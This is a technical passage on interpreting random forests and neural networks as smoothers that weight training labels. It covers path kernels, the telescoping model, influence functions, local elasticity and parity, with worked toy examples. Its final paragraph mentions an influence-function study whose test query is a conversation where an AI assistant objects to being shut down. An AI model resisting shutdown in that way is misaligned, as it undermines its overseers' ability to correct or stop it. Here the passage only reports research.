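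The LocalLSSFind method follows each path from the top of a tree to a leaf. It records the first split on each input, and the direction the path takes there, if the split reduces the variance of the outcomes by at least a set amount. It then calculates two frequencies for each combination of inputs and directions. The global frequency is the chance of meeting the combination on a random path, which goes left or right with equal probability at every split. Because a given pair of directions can occur on at most about a quarter of such paths, the method multiplies the frequency for pairs by 4, for triples by 8, and so on. The local frequency is the share of trees in which the query's path contains the combination. LocalLSSFind keeps the smallest combinations that have a high global frequency, then discards those with a low local frequency.

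The guarantee is that, with probability approaching one as the data grow, the method returns exactly the combinations whose conditions hold at the query, up to a chosen maximum size. A simpler version does the same for single inputs. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bounded.
- No input belongs to more than one threshold rule, and the number of relevant inputs stays fixed. The number of irrelevant inputs may grow, provided that its logarithm grows more slowly than the number of cases.
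- The trees grow ever deeper, every split leaves a minimum share of the volume on each side, and each split considers a fixed fraction of the inputs.
- Every tree uses all the training data, without bootstrapping.
- The query does not lie exactly on a threshold, and the method's cut-offs are small enough.

Requiring that no two rules share an input excludes the product problem, because when inputs are either 1 or −1, writing $x_1x_2$ with threshold rules takes at least two rules that share an input. Under this requirement, each relevant input changes the average outcome on its own, so the trees can find it.

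The result also depends on what "locally important" means. Under the threshold model, the true slope is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, so a slope at a fine enough resolution would miss every relevant input. LocalLSSFind can find them, but it counts neither input as locally important for a 5 kg parcel going 7 km, because the weight condition fails. Raising the weight above 15 kg would still add 8 minutes, so someone who wants to know what would change the prediction needs a different definition.

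Vuk and colleagues tested the method on data from their own model, with 20 inputs, 500 trees and either 1,000 or 10,000 cases. The local frequencies were often close to 1 for combinations whose conditions held and mostly close to 0 for the others. The separation was less clear with two rules than with one and improved with more data. For rules with four inputs, adding local frequencies sometimes gave a worse ranking than using global frequencies alone, because few training cases share such a long path with the query.

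In the same simulations, TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees, failed to separate the combinations that applied at the query from those that did not. This comparison favours LocalLSSFind, because the data came from the model it assumes and TreeSHAP is designed for a different task, dividing up the forest's prediction.

They also applied the method to 3,373 criminal defendants in Florida, using a forest to predict who received a high COMPAS score for the risk of violent reoffending. The forest gave two defendants the same probability of a high score, 84 per cent. The method attributed this mainly to the number of prior offences for a 35-year-old with 13, and to the combination of youth and prior offences for a 23-year-old with four. Both accounts are plausible, but nobody knows the true function behind the scores. Age and prior offences are also unlikely to be independent, so the theorem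 does not cover this example, and Vuk and colleagues expect the method to perform worse as correlations between inputs increase.

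## Writing a neural network's prediction as a weighted sum of training labels

A random forest's weights come from counting shared leaves, which a neural network doesn't have. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and after training it makes predictions without using the training data. Any weights on the training outcomes, usually called labels in the literature on networks, must therefore come from how those outcomes changed the parameters. Path kernels and the telescoping model follow the network through training step by step, while influence functions use only the finished network.

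### One step of training

Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's prediction at $x$ when its parameters are $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$ lists how much that prediction would change per unit change in each parameter. The tangent kernel scores the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients:

$$K_\theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x') .$$

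The score is large when the same parameter changes would move both predictions strongly in the same direction, and negative when those changes would move the predictions in opposite directions.

Gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors changes the parameters by $\gamma \sum_i (y_i - f_\theta(x_i))\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$ at each step, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the prediction at $x$ changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with this parameter change:

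$$\Delta f(x) \approx \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\theta(x, x_i)\,\bigl(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\bigr) .$$

One step therefore adds a kernel-weighted sum of the current training errors.

We can check the formula on a toy network with two parameters, $f(x) = abx$. Both parameters start at 1, and the training cases have inputs 1 and 2 and outcomes 2 and 4. The network predicts 1 and 2 for them, so the errors are 1 and 2. The gradient at $x$ is $(bx, ax)$ and the tangent kernel is $(a^2+b^2)\,xx'$, which gives scores of 6 and 12 for a query at 3. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the formula raises the prediction there by $0.01 \times (6 \times 1 + 12 \times 2) = 0.30$, from 3 to 3.30. The actual gradient step moves $a$ and $b$ to 1.05, and the network then predicts 3.3075. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the formula gives 6.00 and the network 6.75, so a step ten times as large increases the formula's error a hundredfold,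 from 0.0075 to 0.75.

The kernel also changes during training. In the toy network, $a^2+b^2$ starts at 2 and ends at 4. The tangent kernel of a very wide network provably stays constant in some settings, but in practice it generally varies, as Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) note in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*.

### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, added up all the steps. As the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the parameters follow a smooth curve and the sum over steps becomes an integral over training time. Let $f_0$ be the untrained network, $K_t$ the tangent kernel at time $t$, and $e_i(t)$ the error on case $i$ at that time. Then

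$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i \int K_t(x, x_i)\, e_i(t)\, dt .$$

Domingos defined the path kernel as $P(x, x_i) = \int K_t(x, x_i)\,dt$. Multiplying and dividing each term by it gives his theorem:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i(x)\, P(x, x_i), \qquad a_i(x) = \frac{\int K_t(x, x_i)\, e_i(t)\, dt}{\int K_t(x, x_i)\, dt} .$$

The theorem covers any model whose output is differentiable in its parameters and any differentiable loss, with the negative derivative of the loss replacing the error. Domingos concluded that such models are approximately kernel machines, which predict by comparing the query with stored training cases, and that this makes deep networks much easier to interpret.

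In an ordinary kernel machine, however, each training case has a fixed coefficient, and the query affects the prediction only through the kernel. Here the coefficients and the starting term both depend on the query, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark. Incudini, Grossi and colleagues (2022) adapt the idea to quantum computing in *The Quantum Path Kernel* and write the coefficients explicitly as functions of the query.

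This is a serious objection, because coefficients that may vary with $x$ can make almost any kernel fit any predictor. Wherever the kernel is not zero, we could reproduce $f$ exactly by giving one training case the coefficient $f(x)/K(x, x_1)$ and every other case zero. Domingos's theorem is stronger, since it derives particular coefficients from the training run, but it does not cleanly separate a case's importance from its similarity to the query. The coefficient can also be undefined. Suppose training lasts one unit of time, and the tangent kernel between a query and a case is 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, while the case's error is 2 in the first half and 1 in the second. The case contributes $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ to the prediction, but its path kernel is zero, so the formula for its coefficient divides by zero.

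The theorem also doesn't show that a prediction is a weighted sum of training labels, because its weights apply to training errors. Each error includes the network's earlier prediction for that case, which depends on the other cases' labels.

### An exact version for finite steps

Real training takes steps of finite size. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the resulting error by treating each step as a straight line between the old and new parameters. The exact change in a prediction is then the parameter change times the average of the query's gradient along that line. In the toy network's first step, both entries of the query's gradient rise from 3 to 3.15 and average 3.075. Since $a$ and $b$ each change by 0.05, the prediction changes by exactly $2 \times 3.075 \times 0.05 = 0.3075$. The gradients of the training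 cases stay at their values from the start of the step, because only those values determined the parameter change.

Adding up the steps gives

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{s} \sum_i a_{i,s}\, K_s(x, x_i),$$

where $K_s$ is the averaged kernel for step $s$. The coefficient $a_{i,s}$ depends on the case and the step but not on the query, which answers the objection to Domingos. The constant $b$ requires an untrained network that gives the same output everywhere, and Bell and colleagues arrange this by setting the final layer's parameters to zero.

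This representation requires a separate kernel machine for every training step. The machines merge into one if the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output never changes. Squared error doesn't meet this condition because the errors shrink as the network learns. Classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss do meet it if we treat the log-probabilities as the output, because the loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, and its derivative is always −1. But every training case then has the same coefficient for its own class, so all differences in how cases are weighted come from the kernel. The kernel also handles training inputs differently from query inputs, so it can jump where a query coincides with a training case.

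To approximate the average, Bell and colleagues evaluated the query's gradient at 100 points within each step on simulated data with three classes, and matched the network to machine precision. They then tried a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 1, 10 and 200 evaluations per step. With one evaluation, as in earlier path-kernel approximations, the kernel's predictions did not match the network's accurately. They concluded that an accurate match requires a careful approximation of the average.

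### The telescoping model

Jeffares and colleagues kept the simpler approximation, with one evaluation per step, but solved for the outcomes. Their model's name comes from writing the trained network as the untrained one plus the change at every step, a sum in which all the intermediate predictions cancel. They replace each change with its tangent-kernel approximation. After the first step, collecting the terms that contain outcomes gives

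$$f_1(x) \approx \underbrace{\sum_i \gamma K_0(x, x_i)\, y_i}_{s(x)\,y} \;+\; \underbrace{f_0(x) - \sum_i \gamma K_0(x, x_i)\, f_0(x_i)}_{c(x)} .$$

The first part is a weighted sum of the outcomes. The second, $c(x)$, is a remainder that comes from the untrained network's predictions. For the toy network and a query at 3, the weights are 0.06 and 0.12, and the remainder is $3 - 0.06 \times 1 - 0.12 \times 2 = 2.70$.

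In later steps, the errors involve the network's current predictions for the training cases. Those are weighted sums plus remainders too, so we can substitute them and keep going. Write $k_t(x)$ for the list of tangent-kernel scores at step $t$ between $x$ and the training cases, and $k_{t,j}(x)$ for the score of case $j$. For gradient descent on all the data at once,

$$s^{(t)}(x) = s^{(t-1)}(x) + \gamma\Bigl(k_t(x) - \sum_j k_{t,j}(x)\, s^{(t-1)}(x_j)\Bigr),$$

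$$c^{(t)}(x) = c^{(t-1)}(x) - \gamma \sum_j k_{t,j}(x)\, c^{(t-1)}(x_j),$$

starting from $s^{(0)} = 0$ and $c^{(0)} = f_0$. The formula for the weights is the one for boosted trees, with tangent-kernel scores in place of leaf weights. Jeffares and colleagues point out this shared structure.

| Toy network, query at 3, γ = 0.01 | Weight of case at 1 | Weight of case at 2 | Remainder | Weighted sum plus remainder | Network's prediction |
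|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| After 1 step | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.70 | 3.30 | 3.31 |
| After 10 steps | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 5.35 | 5.36 |
| Fully trained | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The remainder is zero here because the training cases determine the only slope that this network can have. When a network has more parameters than training cases, the remainder is usually nonzero at new inputs. For example, if the model $f(x) = u + vx$ is trained fully on a single case at $x = 1$, that case's weight for a query at $x = 3$ is 2, and the remainder is $f_0(3) - 2f_0(1)$. The remainder is 1 if training starts from $u=0$ and $v=1$, and −1 if it starts from $u=1$ and $v=0$. Two people who trained this model on the same data from these different starting values would get predictions that differ by 2, and no list of training cases would explain the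 difference.

Jeffares and colleagues tested the approximation on a three-layer network of width 200. They trained it to tell the digit 3 from the digit 5 on 1,000 MNIST images and measured the average absolute difference between the network and the telescoping model on 1,000 others. At small learning rates the difference was negligible, and orders of magnitude smaller than the error from linearising the network once, around its starting parameters. The telescoping model is also more accurate for the toy network. At the end of training, the network gives 6.00, linearising every actual parameter update gives 5.96, and a single linearisation gives 5.49.

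That test used the real parameter updates, whereas the smoother form also replaces the real training errors with ones computed from its own approximate predictions. In the toy network this helps, which is why the table shows 6.00 and not 5.96. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) proves that, for gradient descent with or without momentum and with bounded derivatives, the error of the smoother form is at most a constant times the learning rate. The toy network suggests that this is because each step's error shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the number of steps needed for the same amount of training grows in inverse proportion to the learning rate. The theorem guarantees only that the constant is finite, so we cannot use it to tell whether a particular learning rate is small enough.

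Step size probably explains why Jeffares and colleagues got a good match while Bell and colleagues got a poor one with one evaluation per step. Bell and colleagues added up the gradients of all the training images at each step, which can produce large steps, and Jeffares and colleagues also found that the error grew with the learning rate. Optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the update for each parameter, take larger steps and so need a smaller learning rate to keep the approximation as accurate. In another experiment, Jeffares and colleagues started the parameters at six times their usual size. They had to cut the learning rate to a tenth of the value in the study they were replicating and increase it gradually over the first 100 batches. Anyone analysing an existing network has to accept the learning rate its developers chose, so they need to check the approximation each time.

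The method extends to most common training techniques. Jeffares and colleagues derived the smoother weights for momentum, which makes each update reuse earlier errors; weight decay, which shrinks the contributions of earlier steps; and adaptive learning rates, which change how much each parameter counts in the kernel.

### Influence functions

An influence function measures how much a single observation affects an estimate, and it can be computed without the training history. Statisticians introduced the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to modern machine learning in 2017. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest that it could provide an adaptive kernel for neural networks, as forest weights do for forests, but they do not work out how.

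The usual target is the change in a prediction when training omits one case. Retraining once per case is generally too expensive, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, so the method calculates the effect of counting the case slightly more in the training loss. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on case $i$, and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at the trained parameters. The influence of the case on the prediction at $x$ is

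$$I_i(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(x)^T H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i .$$

The estimated effect of removing the case is $-I_i(x)/n$, the form that *CUPID* (2025) uses to select training data for robots. With squared error, the influence splits into a residual and a kernel:

$$I_i(x) = \bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)\;\nabla_\theta f(x)^T H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i) .$$

Using Verdinelli and Wasserman's suggestion requires choosing between the whole expression and its kernel part. The kernel part, divided by $n$, estimates how much the prediction would change if $y_i$ rose by one unit, which is what a weight measures in a linear smoother. For ordinary least squares, it equals the smoother weight exactly. The whole expression also contains the residual, which is close to zero for many large networks because they fit their training data almost perfectly. The fully trained toy network has residuals of zero,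 so both influences are zero although the smoother weights are 0.60 and 1.20. These zeros correctly give the effect of removing either case, because the other case alone would lead to the same line, but they would be useless as a kernel.

The kernel part can be negative, in which case the matrix in Verdinelli and Wasserman's bandwidth formula may not have a real square root. Taking absolute values would restore the square root, but the resulting numbers would no longer give the network's prediction.

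The formula is hard to apply to deep networks even for its original purpose. It needs the inverse of the Hessian, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points out that a network's Hessian generally has no inverse. In the toy network, raising $a$ and lowering $b$ so that their product stays the same changes no prediction, so the loss is flat in that direction and $H$ has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$. With a constant of 1, the kernel part gives the toy cases weights of 0.55 and 1.09, about 9 per cent too low. In a large network, even approximate versions of the calculation take a lot of computation.

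*Under the Influence* (2026), a November evaluation of the method for language models, gives two more theoretical reasons for doubt: influence functions are highly sensitive to randomness in retraining, and they tend to miss the effects of groups of cases. The toy network illustrates the second problem. Removing either case leaves the prediction at 6, but removing both lowers it to 3, the untrained network's prediction. The individual effects add up to zero, while the joint effect is −3. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) estimates group effects by adding up a more accurate approximation for each case, but its estimate in this example would still be zero.

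The randomness is harder to fix because it affects the target. Two training runs on the same data can produce different networks, and the difference may exceed the effect of removing one case. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore study how the data affect the whole distribution of predictions over training runs. They found cases that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean. They also derived influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the training process, without assuming a convex loss, which helps explain why influence functions can work on neural networks. There is some evidence that influence functions pick up more than surface similarity. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* cites a 2025 experiment in which influence tracked whether cases relied on the same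 internal circuits of a small network trained on two arithmetic tasks.

Influence functions may thus be useful for finding related training cases, but they are the weakest of these options as smoother weights because they need not add up to the prediction.

### How these weights differ from a forest's

| Property | Random forest | Network, telescoping model |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the prediction | Exact | Approximate, better with small steps |
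| Negative weights | Never | Possible |
| Sum of the weights | Always one | Any value |
| Part not attributed to outcomes | None | Remainder from the untrained network |
| What the calculation needs | The fitted trees | Gradients for every case at every step |

The fully trained toy network shows the second and third differences. For the query at 3, its weights sum to 1.8. For a query at −1, they are −0.2 and −0.4. Like boosted weights, these are not shares of a prediction. The formulas also do not show whether a network's weights fall off with distance from the query.

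Tangent-kernel scores are also unbounded, which may explain some of the errors that networks make on unusual inputs. In a boosted model, by contrast, each tree's scores for any query lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one, whether or not the query resembles the training data. Jeffares and colleagues compared boosted trees with networks on four tabular datasets. They held back the most unusual tenth of the inputs and mixed them into the test data in increasing proportions. The networks' errors grew faster than the trees', and the tangent-kernel scores became more extreme relative to those at the training inputs. This is consistent with the explanation, although the experiment did not vary the kernels on their own.

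Wide neural networks, like fully grown forests, smooth more at new inputs than at training inputs. Jeffares and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to separate cats from dogs in 1,000 small images and applied the effective-parameter measure that Curth and colleagues had used for trees. As the networks grew wider, the measure kept rising at the training images, but at new images it fell once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data perfectly. The measure uses the weights on the training labels but not the remainder, so it captures only the part of the prediction that the network learned from outcomes.

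The largest practical difference may be the amount of computation. One repetition of such an experiment, covering at most 22 widths, took 36 hours on average, even though the networks were tiny. Jeffares and colleagues expect the computation to be prohibitive for extremely large networks unless further approximations help. A forest can also produce weights for a new query at any time from its fitted trees. The telescoping model needs the query's gradient at every training step, so the user must either choose the queries before training or save every intermediate set of parameters.

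### Training without the outcomes

Like a forest, the telescoping model is generally an adaptive smoother, because the outcomes affect the parameters, which determine the kernel. If both outcomes in the toy network were 0 instead of 2 and 4, the weights after ten steps would be 0.31 and 0.62 instead of 0.47 and 0.94. The textbook variance formula is therefore no more reliable here than for forests.

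Allerbo and Schön remove this dependence by training the network on placeholder outcomes, either random numbers or zeros, and recording the smoother weights as it trains. They then multiply the weights by the real outcomes. In the toy network, ten training steps on zeros give a remainder of 1.44, and the prediction with the real outcomes is $0.31 \times 2 + 0.62 \times 4 + 1.44$, or about 4.56 with unrounded weights. The result is a truly linear smoother because the real outcomes cannot affect the weights.

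They also needed a way to decide when to stop training without looking at the outcomes. A good predictor's outputs at new inputs should vary about as much as the outcomes do, so they generated artificial inputs and compared the spread of the predictions there with the spread of the outcomes, using a version of the comparison that involves only the weights. A similar adaptation of generalised cross-validation, a standard method for choosing how much to smooth, resulted in no training at all and predictions no better than guessing.

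The experiments used 500 training cases and 100 test cases from each of six datasets, with ten repetitions. The networks had one hidden layer of 200 units. The table gives median accuracy for the two image datasets and the median share of variance explained for the others.

| Dataset | Network, real outcomes | Network, placeholders | Forest, real outcomes | Forest, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
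| MNIST digits | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Steel production | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| CPU run time | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Superconductors | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Power consumption | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The networks lost little or nothing, except on MNIST, while the forests did much worse on every dataset. Allerbo and Schön attribute the forests' worse results to the fact that trees use outcomes to choose their splits. A tree that uses random numbers to choose its splits does not favor the relevant inputs, whereas a network's architecture and the inputs determine a usable kernel before any outcomes are used.

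This may not hold for larger networks. With so few cases and a single hidden layer, even the networks trained on real outcomes classified only about a third of the photographs correctly, far below what modern networks achieve. More of a larger network's accuracy may come from features it learns from the outcomes. Allerbo and Schön do not recommend the method for practical use, partly because it requires recalculating the tangent kernel throughout training.

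The label-free smoother is also a different predictor from the normally trained network, and similar accuracy does not make it a faithful surrogate. If one classifier is right on 82 of 100 images and another is right on 75 of the same images, they disagree on at least 7 and possibly as many as 43.

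## Whether a neural network's weights are local

A neural network's smoother weights need not be concentrated on cases near the query. For example, after the toy network $f(x) = abx$ from the last section is fully trained on cases at 1 and 2, its prediction at 1 gives a weight of 0.2 to the case at 1 and 0.4 to the case at 2. This network is linear in its input, and least squares can also give more weight to a distant case than to a near one. Much of the evidence that nonlinear networks behave more locally comes from measuring the effect of a single training update.

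### The effect of one update

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, updated a network on one labelled input $x$ and measured how far the predictions moved at $x$ and at another input $x'$. If $w$ and $w^+$ are the parameters before and after the update, their measure is

$$S(x, x') = \frac{|f(x', w^+) - f(x', w)|}{|f(x, w^+) - f(x, w)|} .$$

The ratio is 0 if the update left the prediction at $x'$ unchanged and 1 if it moved the predictions at $x$ and $x'$ equally far. A network is locally elastic if the ratio is large when $x'$ is similar to $x$ and shrinks gradually as $x'$ becomes less similar.

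He and Su worked out the ratio for a wide network with one hidden layer and random parameters. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Apart from its sign, the ratio is approximately

$$\frac{x \cdot x' + 1}{\lVert x \rVert^2 + 1} \times \bigl(\text{share of the units active at } x \text{ that are also active at } x'\bigr).$$

A linear network has only the first factor. The table applies the formula to inputs on a circle of radius 8.

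| Angle between the inputs | Distance between them | Ratio, linear network | Ratio, ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 6.1 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 90° | 11.3 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 135° | 14.8 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 180° | 16.0 | 0.97 | 0.08 |

In the linear network, an update moves the prediction on the far side of the circle almost as much as the prediction at $x$, in the opposite direction. In the ReLU network, few units are active on both sides, so most of that effect disappears. The effect still does not decline steadily with angle, since the ratio is higher at 135° than at 90°. Inputs of unequal length cause a bigger problem. With a single input variable, an update at 1 moves the ReLU network's prediction at 10 about 4.3 times as far as its prediction at 1. This may be one reason He and Su needed to normalise their data in the experiments below.

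They first trained networks to separate two classes of points on synthetic shapes, either a pair of curves winding around a torus or a pair of folded boxes, one inside the other. They compared the ratio with the distance between points along the shape. For ReLU networks the correlation was −0.97 on the curves and −0.92 on the boxes. For linear networks of the same size it was −0.48 and −0.14.

These correlations use only pairs of points from the same class. The two boxes are about 1.3 units apart, while opposite corners of the outer box are 26 units apart, so many points have closer neighbours in the other class than in their own. The experiment doesn't show how strongly an update affects those neighbours.

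In the second test, He and Su mixed 1,000 real images from two classes, such as the digits 5 and 8, and trained a network to distinguish them from 1,000 images of other digits. The network never received labels separating the 5s from the 8s, but if an update on a 5 mostly affects other 5s, the recorded changes should separate the two digits. He and Su clustered the images by these changes, using either the ratio or a version that approximates the tangent kernel. The table shows the clustering accuracy, averaged over six pairs of classes, for networks with one hidden layer and squared error; guessing would score 50 per cent.

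| Clustering based on | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels (K-means) | 60.4 | 51.4 |
| Ratio, linear network | 55.5 | 53.6 |
| Ratio, ReLU network | 68.1 | 55.5 |
| Kernel version, linear network | 60.5 | 51.4 |
| Kernel version, ReLU network | 69.6 | 52.1 |

The gains on MNIST are uneven. With the ratio, accuracy was 89.3 per cent for the digits 5 and 9 but only 50.3 per cent for 3 and 5, where plain K-means scored 69.0. The result for 5 and 8 also depended on the other digits in the training data. It was 75.9 per cent with 3 and 9, and between 51 and 61 per cent with five other choices. A convolutional network, which is designed for images, averaged 80.9 per cent with the kernel version, while a three-layer ResNet averaged 62.9. The gains on CIFAR-10 are too small to be much evidence about locality.

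### From updates to finished weights

The effect changes during training. Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, found two phases in regression. The ratio starts small and rises quickly, then stays large, so late updates affect other inputs more than early ones do. Locality is still possible, because a large ratio may fall with distance. Late updates also tend to add less to the smoother weights, since the network already fits most of the training data by then.

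For classifiers, Dan and colleagues replaced the change in a single output with the change in the whole set of class probabilities, and averaged the ratio over several pairs of images. The new measure was larger for two images from the same class than for two from different classes, and the within-class values stayed fairly steady during training. The original ratio showed this far less clearly. The finding supports locality only in a loose sense, because two images of the same class may look very different.

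Even a perfectly local kernel does not guarantee local weights. For a very wide network whose tangent kernel stays fixed, Mori and Ueda (2022), in *Interplay between depth of neural networks and locality of target functions*, give the prediction after full training as

$$f(x) = k(x)^T K^{-1} y ,$$

where $k(x)$ lists the kernel scores between the query and the training cases, and $K$ holds the scores between the training cases themselves. The smoother weights are therefore $k(x)^T K^{-1}$, not the scores. Suppose the kernel is a Gaussian with bandwidth 2, the training cases are at 0, 1 and 2, and the query is at 3. The scores fall steadily with distance, from 0.88 to 0.61 to 0.32, but the corresponding weights are 2.11, −1.86 and 0.69. The inverse matrix corrects for the overlap between the cases, and here it turns a local average into something close to extrapolation along a curve.

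Local elasticity is therefore evidence about the kernel at one training step, whereas the locality claim is about the weights that accumulate over all steps. A direct test would compute the telescoping model's weights and compare them with a stated distance measure.

### Near in what sense

He and Su took a ResNet-152, a large image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and updated it on a photograph of a tabby cat. In raw pixels, the tabby was closer to a photograph of a warplane (a distance of 511) than to one of a tiger cat (854). Yet the update changed the prediction for the tiger cat about 15 times as much as the prediction for the warplane.

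The wider evidence for this example is less clear. He and Su report that updates on 50 tabby cats produced significantly larger changes for 25 tiger cats than for 25 warplanes, but the average ratios they print are higher for the warplanes (6.6) than for the tiger cats (4.4). These averages may not be a good summary, because a few updates that barely changed the tabby's own prediction could inflate them.

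Distance along the data's shape, as in the experiments with synthetic points, is a compromise between distance in pixels and distance in meaning. It matters because real inputs may vary in far fewer ways than their number of measurements suggests. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) quotes a rule for kernel averages: if reaching a given error takes $n_1$ cases with one input, it takes on the order of $n_1^{(4+d)/5}$ cases with $d$ inputs. If one input takes 100 cases, ten inputs take about 400,000. But if the data lie on a smooth curve or surface inside the input space, $d$ is the dimension of that curve or surface. Distance along the shape and straight-line distance nearly agree for nearby points and differ mainly for points farther apart, such as the two ends of a horseshoe.

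The third option is distance in the features that the network has learned. Dan and colleagues expect the relevant distance to depend on these features and to differ from the natural distance between raw inputs. This is plausible, but it can make locality true by definition. If the features are the network's gradients, $g$ at $x$ and $g'$ at $x'$, the tangent kernel equals

$$g \cdot g' = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\lVert g\rVert^2 + \lVert g'\rVert^2 - \lVert g - g'\rVert^2\bigr).$$

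When all gradients have the same length, the score must fall as the distance between gradients grows, for any network. Using features from a hidden layer avoids this exact identity, but those features still come from the predictor under study.

A kernel that is local only in learned features also doesn't show which raw inputs matter. Suppose every parcel in a courier's records weighs 10 kg per kilometre it travels. One network learns distance as its only feature, and another learns parcel weight divided by 10. Every recorded delivery has the same neighbours under both networks, so listing them doesn't show which input either network uses. The difference matters for a 1 kg parcel going 5 km, which the first network compares with 5 km deliveries and the second with 100-metre deliveries.

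Verdinelli and Wasserman's bandwidth matrix wouldn't solve this problem for images. If a network gives weight to images of cats in many poses and colours, those images differ in almost every pixel, so the bandwidths are wide for every pixel even though the pixels determine the prediction. To learn which inputs matter, someone would still have to solve the original problem of explaining how the features depend on the pixels.

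### Functions that vary too much

Bengio and colleagues argue that purely local methods cannot learn some simple functions efficiently. They consider predictors that add up Gaussian kernels centred on training cases, each with its own coefficient, plus a constant. They cite a theorem that such a sum with $k$ Gaussians crosses zero at most $2k$ times along a straight line. A wave that changes sign 1,000 times along a line therefore requires at least 500 Gaussians, and so at least 500 training cases, although a short formula such as $\sin x$ describes it.

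Their main example is parity. The inputs are strings of $d$ bits, and the outcome is 1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. Changing any bit reverses the outcome. Let $\gamma$ be the Gaussian's score for two strings that differ in one bit, so that strings differing in $k$ bits have a score of $\gamma^k$.

With two bits, we can put one Gaussian on each positive corner, 00 and 11. The sum is $1+\gamma^2$ at the positive corners and $2\gamma$ at the negative ones. The first is larger by $(1-\gamma)^2$, so subtracting a constant between the two sums gives every corner the right sign. With three bits, four Gaussians give $1+3\gamma^2$ and $3\gamma+\gamma^3$, a gap of $(1-\gamma)^3$. Each extra bit doubles the number of Gaussians and shrinks the gap.

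Bengio and colleagues proved that computing the parity of $d$ bits requires at least $2^{d-1}$ Gaussians if they all have the same width and are centered on corners of the cube. That is 512 Gaussians for ten bits and 524,288 for twenty.

An ordinary kernel average also fails on parity. Suppose the training data contain every three-bit corner except 000, whose outcome is 1. Its three closest neighbours all have the outcome −1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the positive cases have a total score of 0.75 and the negative ones 1.625, which gives a prediction of −0.37. Changing the bandwidth doesn't help, because for a missing positive corner the sum of the scores times the outcomes is $(1-\gamma)^d - 1$, which is negative for every bandwidth and every number of bits $d$.

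The theorem sets no such limit for neural networks. Its limit depends on where the Gaussians are centred, and Bengio and colleagues note that $d+1$ of them are enough if the centres can lie anywhere. Parity depends only on the number of ones, which takes $d+1$ values, and a network can learn to add up its inputs. The theorem does not show that training would find such a solution, but it does imply that a predictor which gets parity right at corners missing from its training data must be doing something other than averaging nearby corners.

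Mori and Ueda trained networks on a related task. The inputs followed a normal distribution, and the outcome was the sign of the product of two or three of them, so it depended on whether an even or odd number of those inputs were negative. In one experiment, two of the 500 inputs mattered and the networks had 10,000 training cases. Deeper networks misclassified fewer new cases than shallow ones. Distance over all 500 inputs is almost useless here, because the two relevant inputs hardly affect it. But a smoother with narrow bandwidths for those two inputs and wide ones for the rest could also learn the task, so a network's success would not rule out a local kernel that adapts to the outcomes.

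Adapting seems to matter. When Mori and Ueda trained networks to predict the product of two inputs, the error fell with depth, whereas the error of the fixed tangent kernel of a very wide network rose with depth.

### Which texts influence a language model

For a language model, a training text can be close to a query in its words, grammar or meaning. Most of the evidence on locality comes from influence functions and similar estimates, which rank training texts but do not give the weights of a smoother.

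Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found that the kind of similarity between a query and its most influential training texts changed with the size of the model. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its subject. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential texts shared few words with the query but were related in theme, such as one about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Influence still depended on word order, falling almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

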